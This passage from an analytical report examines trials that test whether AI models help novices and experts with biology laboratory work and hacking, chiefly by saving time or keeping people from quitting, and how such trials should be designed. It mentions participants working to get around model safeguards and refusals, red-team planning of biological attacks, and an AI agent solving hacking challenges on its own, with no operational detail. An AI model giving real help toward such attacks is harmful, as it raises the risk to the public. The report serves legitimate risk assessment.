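| RNA quantification | 23 | 22.1 | 22.9 | −0.8 (−1.9 to 0.3) | 2 and 2 |

On the three harder tasks, the model group was no more than a day or two ahead on average, and in cloning it was slightly behind. None of these differences was significant. In both groups, people who succeeded typically needed two attempts.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that models made laboratory work faster in general. More than 80% of people in each group failed each of these tasks, so their times were counted as the full length of the window. In cloning, about 16% of the model group succeeded. If models had saved each of those people ten days, the group's average would have fallen by only 1.6 days, less than the margin of error of about 1.9 days. A large time saving for the few who succeeded could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

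Participants also chose what to work on each day, so someone who finished RNA quantification late may have spent the previous week on cloning. Hong and colleagues therefore treat time to success as a sign of how efficiently people got through the work as a whole, not of their speed on any one task.

### Quick answers that were wrong

Cloning is the clearest example of speed that didn't help. Participants had to request materials before they could start. The model group sent its first requests sooner than the internet-only group but obtained the correct materials no faster. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

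If the researchers had timed only the first request, they would have found a saving. Trials that measure how fast people write a plan may also overstate the time saved unless they check whether the plan is right. A novice who can't spot a bad recommendation may lose more time in the lab than the model saved during planning.

The models' mistakes also affect how far the trial's result applies to newer systems. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This was a barrier in addition to the one commonly cited, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge which a chatbot can't easily convey in text. They contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly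 method with a 2026 model that got both right.

Better models can correct bad advice. A faster first request would save time if it were also correct, so the cloning results may understate how much newer models would help novices. But novices may still be unable to carry out accurate advice, and both groups in the trial named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource.

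### Effort, frustration and attendance

In the first week, participants with and without models gave the same average ratings for effort (5.7) and frustration (5.1). By the eighth week, effort had fallen to 5.1 with models and 5.4 without, and frustration to 4.1 with models and 4.5 without. Both differences favour the model group but are small, given that individual ratings typically varied by about two points around the average. The differences might have been larger if models had made the work much less tedious.

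The published figures average the ratings across all tasks. People with models also tended to get further, so they may have spent more of their time on the difficult later stages. The equal ratings are evidence against a large reduction in drudgery, but the averages could still hide a smaller reduction on particular tasks.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped. The researchers had asked about time and number of attempts as well as success.

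Access to the models also had little effect on whether people stayed in the trial. Of the 77 participants with models, 64 met the attendance standard, as did 64 of the 76 without. This is weak evidence about persistence, because the researchers paid participants to attend.

Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, though the estimate was imprecise, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Righetti notes in his post for METR that a trial like this measures a model's ability together with people's skill in using it. Many participants may have been slow to learn, so the trial could underestimate what practised users would gain.

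### Progress through intermediate steps

Few people completed the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far each participant got. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, beginning with a participant's own report of having started. A larger share of the model group reached each step except the final step of cloning.

Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 steps in its summary, rather than 21 of 22, and doesn't explain the difference. The summary probably covers only the three core tasks, which have 5, 7 and 5 steps. The other five steps are in RNA quantification, and the model group was ahead on all of them, so leaving them out would account for the difference.

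Either count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps are not independent. If they were, one group would almost never lead on 21 of 22 by chance. Nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to the end. The model group's lead in cell culture also carried over into virus production, because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt it.

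A statistical analysis of these steps put the probability that AI models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. At 81%, there is still almost a one in five chance that the models made no difference or held people back. Before the trial, the researchers had also registered one intermediate milestone for each of the four tasks. The model group did better on three, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In virus production, ten people in each group reached the milestone.

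The first steps of a task are the most relevant to quitting, because participants had to be in the laboratory anyway and never starting a task was the closest many of them came to giving up on it. A larger share of the model group reported starting each task. Hong and colleagues suggest that models lowered early barriers such as researching a method and identifying the materials.

The earlier example in which faster planning raised the number of finishers by two-thirds assumed that the people helped by faster planning would do as well at the bench as anyone else. In the trial, more people with models started cloning, but fewer of them finished it.

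## What other trials found about time, effort and accuracy

Other trials comparing people with and without models offer little evidence that models save time. OpenAI timed 100 people as they answered questions about biological threats and found no difference in how long the two groups took. In a hacking trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, novices who finished a challenge took less than half as long with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with models were much more accurate than people with only the internet, however long they worked. This contradicts the convenience objection's assumption that both groups would reach the same score.

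### Whether people used saved time to write more

OpenAI ran its 2024 trial with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

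Graders scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long each question took and asked participants to rate its difficulty.

With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though it notes that a test of total accuracy alone would have given a significant result. Questions took about 20 to 30 minutes on average, and there was no evidence that GPT-4 made either cohort faster. Ratings of difficulty didn't differ significantly either.

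A model may save time even if participants take equally long with and without it, because they can spend the time saved improving their answers. Suppose someone without a model takes 25 minutes to write an answer that scores 5 out of 10. With a model, the same person reaches that score in 15 minutes and spends another 10 raising it to 6. The researchers would record equal times and a one-point gain in accuracy. They would see the ten-minute saving only if they knew when the answer would first have scored 5.

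Some of OpenAI's observations fit this explanation. People with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question, and their answers tended to be longer and include more relevant details. Most participants also had time to spare, since the median participant finished in about three hours and only two of the 100 ran out.

But a long answer can be quick to produce if a model wrote most of it. OpenAI suggests that the gain in completeness may partly reflect the length of model output, because people searching the web don't write down every detail they find. Participants may also have spent the time reading and checking what the model wrote. We can't determine from the final answers and total times which of these happened.

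Refusals may also have cancelled out any time GPT-4 saved the students. The students used the standard version, and some spent what OpenAI calls "a non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of student conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% for experts, who had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. Refusals therefore can't explain why the experts weren't faster.

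The trial could also have missed a modest saving. If the time people took on a question had a standard deviation of 10 minutes (an invented figure), the margin of error for the difference in average times with 25 people per group would be about 5.5 minutes, more than a fifth of a 25-minute task.

In RAND's earlier red-team study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), small teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The study limited working time instead of comparing it, giving the teams seven weeks and each member at most 80 hours. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

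One team with a model said, as a criticism, that the model "just saves time". If a team used the saved time to improve its plan, its score should have risen. But if a team stopped before 80 hours with a plan no better than anyone else's, a comparison of scores would have missed the time it saved.

Differences between the teams probably mattered more than either effect. Partway through, after some teams struggled with the chatbots' safety features, RAND added a team with a lot of experience of language models. It scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding original team (Walsh, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The RAND researchers concluded that who was on a team seemed to affect scores more than whether it had a model. With so few teams, variation that large could easily hide a time saving.

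### When the internet-only group doesn't catch up

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices more time and checked their progress along the way. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, in a second cohort, had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, each either with or without models.

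The time limit was 90 minutes per question for four of the eight sets of tasks, and between 4 and 13 hours for the others. Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes. They could stop before the limit if they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since its confidence interval is for one. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, which is 0.05/0.95 (0.053) at 5% accuracy and 0.17/0.83 (0.205) at 17%. Their ratio is 3.9, close to 4.16 given the rounding. The improvement is large, but "4.16 times as accurate" overstates it.

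Scores in the model group rose over time on most sets of tasks, while scores in the internet-only group barely changed. Scale Labs, the Scale AI research group that ran the trial with SecureBio, says the model group's advantage often grew as people spent longer on a task. If models had only tripled people's speed, the internet-only group's score after 90 minutes would have matched the model group's score after 30 and would still have been rising. On these questions, the models seem to have given novices an ability they otherwise lacked, at least within the time allowed.

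The trial is weaker evidence about what novices could do with more time, since a score that stays flat for an afternoon could still rise over several months. An English graduate is unlikely to learn much virology in 90 minutes but might learn a good deal in three months. Most of the people answering written questions were hourly staff with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to persist once they were stuck. They also couldn't tell whether a guess was right, whereas a failed experiment often shows that something has gone wrong.

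Scores were similar in only one set of tasks, a long virology design problem on which the internet-only group averaged 58% and the model group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, so nobody had to search for it. If the model group finished this problem faster, that would show a time saving without greater accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chart completion times for each set of tasks, along with participants' guesses at how long they would have taken in the other group, but draw no conclusions about speed in the main text.

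One participant who worked on the virology problem without a model wrote that a model would have "expedited the process", though it seemed less necessary than on other tasks. Such guesses show that people expected a model to save them time, which might encourage someone to start a project. But they are a poor substitute for timing people, because people often misjudge how long their work takes.

Working with models seems to have felt easier in some ways and more irritating in others. People without models mostly rated the tasks' difficulty at 8 to 10 out of 10, while people with models tended to give lower ratings. But when the researchers used a language model to classify participants' written comments, signs of frustration were more common in the model group, by an estimated 39 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 65). The researchers suggest that models took over tedious work but also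 produced long text that was hard to follow.

The comment form may account for some of the extra frustration that people with models reported. They got a question about specific instances when the model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", while people without models got one about the biggest roadblocks they had faced.

*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter post drafted with AI help, questions how much the accuracy gain means, arguing that 17% is still a low level of competence. But a low score doesn't show that someone with a model is far below expert level, because these questions were hard even for experts. On a test of virology troubleshooting that required picking every correct statement, experts scored 22%, novices with models 28% and novices without them 5%.

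The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the experts might have scored higher with equal time.

*Novice Uplift?* makes a better point about safeguards: most of the trial's questions were too harmless to trigger a refusal. Almost 90% of people with models gave no sign of trouble getting past safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards hardly impede misuse. But such harmless questions provide little evidence of how much time refusals would add for someone asking for help with an attack.

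### When biology sets the pace

Getting answers faster may not save much time in a laboratory. In the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a protein. The procedure took about three days, and the bacteria generally had to grow overnight after each of the first two days. Even instant answers from a model couldn't have shortened those waits, so the model could save days only by helping people avoid repeating the work.

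Most of the failures came on the second day. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT passed that day's work, compared with one of the four internet-only participants who reached it. Those who eventually completed the procedure needed an average of 1.25 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.67 without it. But if ChatGPT made no difference, a gap in first-attempt completions at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

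Completing the procedure didn't always mean that it had worked. A laboratory test detected the protein in samples from three of the four people who finished with ChatGPT and two of the three who finished without it. The ChatGPT user whose sample failed the test had completed everything on the first attempt.

While designing the study, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It kept giving instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only model used in the pilot seemed to avoid such mistakes. Volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and generally went back to text.

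The pilot can't show how long someone working alone would stay stuck, because experts helped the volunteers, for instance by suggesting how to word another question to the model. This help probably hid some delays that a model might reduce and some that it might cause.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an article comparing the trial by Zhang and colleagues with the Active Site trial, concludes that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It also says a novice might be able to plan an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out.

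Faster planning would matter more if someone else could do the bench work quickly. In the earlier example, planning took one month and bench work took nine, so making planning five times faster saved only 8% of the total time. If the bench work took someone else one month, the same improvement would cut the project from 2 months to 1.2, saving 40%. The article notes that this combination remains relatively unexplored.

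### Hacking trials

Hacking exercises are easier to time than laboratory work because they happen on computers. In 2024, Meta tested its Llama 3 model with 62 employees, half of whom were experienced in attacking computer systems. Each person did one exercise with only the internet, then a different one with the model as well. Meta measured how many phases of an attack people completed and how long each phase took, and reported no significant uplift. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice could have made the model look more useful than it was, and tiredness could have made it look less useful.

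A larger trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to separate groups. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, describe a RAND study for the UK's AI Security Institute with 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. They had eight hours to work on three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps from start to finish. Half of them had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

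AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference in speed was statistically significant, and few of the differences in completion rate were.

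If those speed-ups were real, they could considerably increase the share of people who finish the task. Under the constant-rate formula, half of people finish without AI when their average patience equals the average length of the task. A 2.2-fold speed-up would raise that share to 69%, and a 1.4-fold speed-up to 58%.

The speed figures cover only people who finished. The Active Site trial avoided this problem by using survival curves. Suppose two people finish without AI, one in four hours and the other in six, for an average of five. With AI, they would take two and three hours, but a third person who couldn't finish without AI now finishes in seven, so the average is four. The averages imply that AI made people 1.25 times as fast, although it doubled the speed of the two who could already do the task. The comparison could also overstate the speedup if the extra finishers were unusually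 quick.

The trial also suggests that AI affected whether people kept going. For novices, the gain was largest on the opening questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to a combination of basic skills and "motivation to continue with the rest of the attack chain". They advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer. The result is some of the most direct evidence from any trial that a model might reduce quitting, but the researchers can't say how much of the effect was motivation and how much was skill. As in the Active Site trial's cloning task, getting further at the start didn't help most people finish the hard tasks.

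Refusals slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of these, about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed at least three follow-up messages. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, where most questions were harmless, far fewer people seem to have had this trouble.

RAND's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe testing Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, on the same challenges in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

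For the harder attacks, the tool improved ability as well as speed, since people with chatbots had almost always failed them in eight hours. But the researchers ran the tool themselves and didn't test whether novices could do the same. One model also saved time by building on progress another model had left on the target. The targets had no active defenders, so the speed of the attacks doesn't show whether they would have finished before defenders responded.

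AI tools can also slow a beginner down. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice through several hacking contests with an AI tool. One challenge took her seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8 hours for other players, partly because the tool couldn't operate a program for inspecting code and she had to do the calculation herself. Another took ten hours, compared with an average of 3.25. With only one participant, the study can't establish what usually happens, but it illustrates how a tool's mistakes can use up the time it saves.

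The closest example of similar accuracy at greater speed comes from a defensive task. In the pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), eight PhD students fixed software security flaws, sometimes with a model and sometimes without. They averaged 13.8 minutes with the model and 15.6 without it. Their fixes passed the security tests 50% of the time with the model and 44% without it, but passed tests of whether the software still worked slightly less often with the model. There were only 16 submissions with the model and 16 without, so each difference in pass rate amounts to a single submission.

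The 20-minute limit may have made the time saving look smaller than it was. Participants said 20 minutes was often not enough without help, and the researchers extended the limit for their main study. If someone would have needed 30 minutes without the model but had to stop at 20, the recorded time saving would be ten minutes too small.

### The results side by side

| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | Effect on time | Effect on accuracy or completion |
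|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | 5 hours for five questions | None found | Up 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10, not significant |
| Mouton and colleagues | Small teams | 80 hours per person over seven weeks | Working time capped | No measurable change in risk |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | No conclusion drawn | From about 5% to 17%, significant |
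| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Two attempts of about three days | Fewer repeats, but too few people to tell | From 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 finishing |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | 8 hours | Finishers 2.2 (novices) and 1.4 (technical) times as fast, not significant | Up 18 and 5 points on the easiest attack, mostly not significant overall |
| *Helpful or Harmful?* pilot | 8 PhD students | 20 minutes per task | 13.8 minutes, down from 15.6 | Security tests passed: 50%, up from 44% |

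None of these trials lasted long enough to show the kind of quitting that matters most for a long project, where months of setbacks might make an attacker give up. Participants answered questions for an afternoon or worked on a plan for 80 hours.

### Time savings for specialists

Specialists who can already do a task may gain speed from a model without gaining any new ability. Much of the evidence for this is self-reported rather than timed. Testers for OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 said the model shortened some research by several hours. Ten months later, OpenAI's timed trial found no time savings among experts, even though they had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions.

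These findings are compatible. The questions in the trial took less than half an hour on average, so no model could have saved several hours on one of them. The earlier testers may also have picked questions that involved unusually long searches. A fairer test of their claim would give experts problems that take a day or more without a model.

Results from hacking are mixed on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In RAND's trial, the technical participants seemed to gain less speed than the novices. A three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises, suggested that AI agents brought large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less skilled ones (Mitchell, 2026, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*).

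The contest is weaker evidence because nobody randomly assigned teams to use AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the analysis compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams, and calls the results a "controlled dataset". But the teams with AI agents may have been more skilled or better prepared to begin with. All teams also had the same 72 hours, so the results don't show whether a team that solved more challenges worked faster or could solve problems that others never would have.

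Both patterns could still be real. A chatbot can explain basics that specialists already know, which would help novices more. Directing a group of agents may take skills that novices lack, but specialists may not keep that advantage. By April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues could solve RAND's challenges with instructions that required almost no expertise.

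## Designing a trial that measures speed and persistence

Researchers usually have people in an uplift trial work until a fixed deadline, then compare their results. This suits a comparison of accuracy but hides much of the effect of a faster or less tedious path. Pay keeps people from quitting, the deadline determines whether a difference in speed affects the scores, and a common way of handling dropouts removes the effect of quitting from the results.

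### Pay and the freedom to stop

A participant who left the Active Site trial after the tenth of its 39 sessions gave up 116 hours of paid work and a completion bonus. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, the lost pay would be $2,320, not counting the bonus. A lone attacker who quits loses no wages and gains free time.

Hong and colleagues also accepted only people who were available for the whole trial, which probably excluded some of those most likely to leave. Participants had good reason to stay, although they could withdraw at any time and keep the pay they had earned.

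In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mainly address how AI developers should report benchmark results, but they also offer preliminary advice on uplift trials. They point out that the attackers of most concern are often highly motivated and persistent, and suggest paying participants an hourly rate suited to their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Paying participants this way is sensible if the aim is to find out what a determined person can do, but the trial then can't show whether a model would keep a less determined person going.

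To measure persistence, researchers have to let participants quit without losing pay. They could offer participants easy, dull work in another room at the same wage and let them switch to it permanently at any time. Anyone who stayed with the laboratory task would be choosing it over an equally well-paid alternative. Researchers could also raise the wage for the dull work to measure how much extra pay it takes to draw people away.

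Researchers could also estimate when each person would have quit. Every week, participants would name the smallest payment they would accept to abandon the task permanently, and the researchers would pay that amount to a few people chosen at random. Participants would have a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might act on any answer. Most participants would not be chosen and would continue, so the researchers would also learn whether those willing to quit for a small payment would have succeeded. Asking people whether they would have stayed without pay costs less, but they may not know the answer.

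A trial could randomize both pay and access to a model, with half of each access group on an hourly wage and half free to switch. This would show whether the model matters more when participants aren't paid to persist. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that detecting this kind of interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference between groups. A trial the size of Active Site's would then need about 600 participants.

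Letting people leave creates another problem, because those who know they didn't get the model may lose heart, which *Principles and Guidelines* calls "resentful demoralization". In the Active Site trial, the internet-only group became more convinced over time that models would have helped. If they could have quit without penalty, some might have left out of disappointment, which an attacker who never expected to have a model wouldn't feel. Researchers could reduce this problem by promising the control group access to the models afterwards and by asking everyone who leaves why.

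### Where the deadline falls

In this invented trial, everyone in the internet-only group takes exactly twice as long as their counterpart in the model group.

| Group | Days each person needs | Finished by day 10 | Finished by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model | 4, 6, 8, 9, 15 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internet only | 8, 12, 16, 18, 30 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

People with the model appear four times as likely to succeed if the trial ends on day 10, but the model appears to make no difference if the trial ends on day 30.

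Researchers should record when each participant finishes and run the trial for as long as the budget allows. They should also announce in advance the dates on which they will compare success rates, so that they can't pick the date with the largest difference after seeing the results. The main comparison date should reflect how long a real attacker would plausibly have.

A trial can also impose deadlines that its designers didn't want. For logistical reasons, the Active Site researchers couldn't open the RNA quantification task until the 23rd session, so participants had only about three weeks for it. Participants could start virus production only after they succeeded at cell culture. Someone who succeeded on day 31, the model group's median, had about 22 days left for virus production, while someone who succeeded on day 45, the internet-only group's median, had about eight.

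Time saved on cell culture could therefore have raised the success rate at virus production, even if models didn't help with that task. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of models on individual tasks because of prerequisites and timing. A future trial could give all participants the same number of days for a task, counted from when it opens to them. It could also let them start each stage with sound materials, whatever happened in the previous one, although this would make the trial less like a real project.

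### Tasks that everyone or nobody finishes

If the invented trial ended on day 3, nobody in either group would have finished, so the groups' scores would be equal, as they are on day 30, when everyone has finished. Finishing times still show who was faster if everyone finishes, but there are none to compare if nobody does. A task that is too hard is therefore worse for measuring speed than one that is too easy.

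*Principles and Guidelines* tells researchers to check for both problems in a pilot, but pilots can mislead. Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to plan the size of their trial and assumed that 53% of the internet-only group would succeed at cell culture, which was close to the actual 55%. But they also assumed 58.5% for molecular cloning, where the actual figure was 18%, and 42% for virus production, where it was 12%. They recommend larger pilots or longer trials.

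Researchers can divide the task into steps and time each one, so that the trial still produces useful data if the full task proves too hard. Active Site recorded how many people reached each step, and a future trial could also compare how quickly they reached it.

Tasks that are too hard can also produce false reassurance. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls within limits set in advance. In principle, this is better than treating a failure to find an effect as proof that there isn't one. But in the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the difference in average cloning time ran from about 1.5 days faster with models to 2.3 days slower. That result would pass an equivalence test with limits of three days either way, mainly because so few people in either group succeeded. Researchers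 should therefore require a minimum number of successes before they claim that two groups worked equally fast.

### People who quit

Active Site counted people who left as failures in its main comparison of success rates, but treated them as censored in its analysis of time. The time analysis used what guidelines for drug trials call a "hypothetical" strategy, which estimates how long people would have taken if nobody had left.

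That is a reasonable way to study speed, but it removes any effect the model has on persistence. In this invented 30-day trial with ten people per group, the model's only effect is to stop people from quitting.

| | Internet only | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed on day 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Quit on day 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Succeed on day 20 | 2 of the 4 left | 4 of the 8 left |
| Still trying on day 30 | 2 | 4 |
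| Estimated success with quitters censored | 60% | 60% |
| Success with quitting as an outcome | 40% | 60% |

If quitters are censored, 80% of the internet-only group haven't succeeded after day 10. Half of those still trying succeed on day 20, so the share without success falls to 40% and the estimated success rate is 60%. This assumes that half of the four quitters would also have succeeded. The same calculation gives 60% for the model group, so the model appears to have had no effect.

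Analysts can instead treat quitting as a competing outcome, because someone who has given up can no longer succeed. The internet-only group then has four successes, four quitters and two people still trying, a success rate of 40%. The model group has six successes and four people still trying, so the model raised the success rate to 60% without making anyone faster.

Researchers should report both analyses, because success rates alone can't separate speed from persistence. They should also report the finishing and quitting rates among people still trying, which are *s* and *q* in the completion formulas. In this example, both groups have the same finishing rate and only their quitting rates differ.

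Censoring is still appropriate for people who are working when the trial ends, and often for those who leave for unrelated reasons, such as moving to another city. Researchers need exit interviews to distinguish people who left for unrelated reasons from those who gave up.

The choice probably made little difference to Active Site's comparison, because 13 people with models and 12 without left early or attended too few sessions. But participants could also abandon a task without leaving the trial. Someone who gave up on cloning after a week and spent the rest of the summer on cell culture presumably still counted as trying to clone. Researchers could catch this by logging what participants work on in each session and asking them to report when they give up on a task.

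### Feeling faster

Asking people how much time a model saved them is much easier than timing them, but the answers can be badly wrong. Becker and colleagues at METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

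The programmers predicted that AI would reduce their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Those tools are now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a later trial, in which AI made programmers from the first trial an estimated 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable, partly because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI would have saved the most time on those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit.

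As people get used to working with models, those who depend on them most may refuse to join uplift trials because they could be assigned to the internet-only group. The remaining volunteers may then be unusually comfortable working without a model. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment. Researchers should record how many people decline because they might have to work without a model.

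A trial should time people and also ask them how fast they think they are working, because even a mistaken impression of speed may affect whether they quit. In the earlier example of a 12-month task and an average patience of 2 months, 14.3% of people finished. Suppose a model makes that work take 19% longer, but people feel they are making progress and would now work for 3 months on average before quitting. Under the constant-rate formula, 17.4% finish, so more people succeed even though the model slows them down.

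### Comparing experts with themselves

Experts vary so much in experience that a small trial could easily put most of the fastest ones in one group. A crossover trial avoids this because each expert does one task with only the internet and a similar one with a model, and the trial compares their completion times. Half the experts use the model first and half use it second, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions.

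Suppose a task takes an expert 10 hours with the internet and 6 with a model, and practice makes whichever task comes second 20% faster. Experts who start without the model take 10 hours and then 4.8, while those who start with it take 6 hours and then 8. The averages are 9 hours without the model and 5.4 with it, so the trial correctly finds a 40% saving.

Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem if people learn from the model itself. Suppose experts who use the model first learn a technique that cuts their later internet-only task from 8 hours to 6. The internet-only average falls to 8 hours, and the apparent saving shrinks to 32.5%. A break between the tasks won't help much, because the experts will still know the technique.

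Researchers can check for this by comparing only each participant's first task, which in this example gives the correct 40%. But that compares different people, which the crossover was meant to avoid. They could also choose two tasks that share little knowledge, though such tasks are harder to match in difficulty.

Crossover trials are less suitable for measuring persistence. Someone who quits the first task may not come back for the second. People who have the model first may also give up sooner once they lose it, as former AI users did in the reading experiment described earlier, and this would exaggerate how much the model increases persistence.

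### What the guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers record when people start and finish, how much of that time they spend working, and how often they query the model or revise their work. It also recommends reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. The adjustment can hide the model's effect on persistence. If people with a model work 30 hours, people without one work 20, and both make the same progress per hour, adjusting for hours removes the difference between the groups, even though the model may be why the first group worked ten hours longer.

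The document recommends that researchers hold exit interviews, compare withdrawals between groups, and treat unequal dropout as a possible sign of harm to participants. It also recommends tracking dropout during the trial, with limits set in advance that can trigger a review or stop data collection. In a trial of persistence, unequal dropout may be the main finding, so these limits could stop the trial because the effect had appeared. The precautions are sensible when dropout is only a source of bias.

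One of its examples also gets the direction of the bias wrong. It describes a control group whose weakest members drop out, and concludes that the more skilled group left behind inflates the apparent effect of AI. If researchers analyse only the people who remain, a more skilled control group would make the effect look smaller. Leaving out quitters could therefore hide how much a model helps by keeping weaker people going.

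The guidance also conflicts on how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a *P* value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues regard missing a real danger as the more serious error. They suggest the usual threshold of 0.05, with enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter.

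Active Site's estimate that models saved about six days on cell culture had a *P* value of 0.02, which meets the looser threshold but not the stricter one. For a safety decision, it seems better to use the looser threshold to decide whether to investigate further, and the stricter one to decide whether to claim that the saving is real.

### Whether volunteers can stand in for attackers

McCaslin and colleagues warn that convenience samples may not resemble attackers. Employees of AI companies may have more technical skill than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know more about the subject. Researchers can reduce these differences by recruiting more widely and reporting participants' backgrounds, but motivation will always differ because they can't recruit people who intend to kill.

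Trial tasks also differ from real attacks, because researchers have to use harmless substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks, which could still leave nearly three-quarters unexplained. Researchers could run the same check on persistence by seeing whether people who quit a one-week task early also quit an eight-week task early, but they couldn't extend the check to a real attack.

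Volunteers probably stand in for attackers better on speed than on persistence. How long a procedure takes depends largely on the task and the person's skill, and researchers can find volunteers with the relevant skills. Whether someone quits depends much more on what they hope to gain. An attacker may be driven by hatred or held back by fear of arrest, and neither applies to a volunteer. A trial can therefore estimate the finishing rate with some confidence, but analysts should combine that estimate with a wide range of quitting rates.

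A trial that lets people quit would still be useful, because volunteers are more like people who start casually than people who are determined, and time savings matter most for the casual group. If volunteers with models quit as early and as often as those without, the argument that models keep impatient people going would be much weaker. If they persisted longer, researchers could see at which stage the model had helped.

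## Whether risk thresholds count time and cost savings

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. These thresholds differ on whether they count a model that halves the time an attack takes but doesn't change the final success rate of people who keep trying.

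*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes outcome-based thresholds from risk thresholds. For an outcome-based threshold, a company describes a scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and assesses how much a model would contribute to it. For a risk threshold, the company decides what level of risk is unacceptable, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Saved time counts towards a risk threshold whenever it makes an attack more likely. Whether it counts towards an outcome-based threshold depends on what the company accepts as a contribution. The Forum considers risk thresholds the more direct measure, but hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain.

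### Google's move from cost to harm

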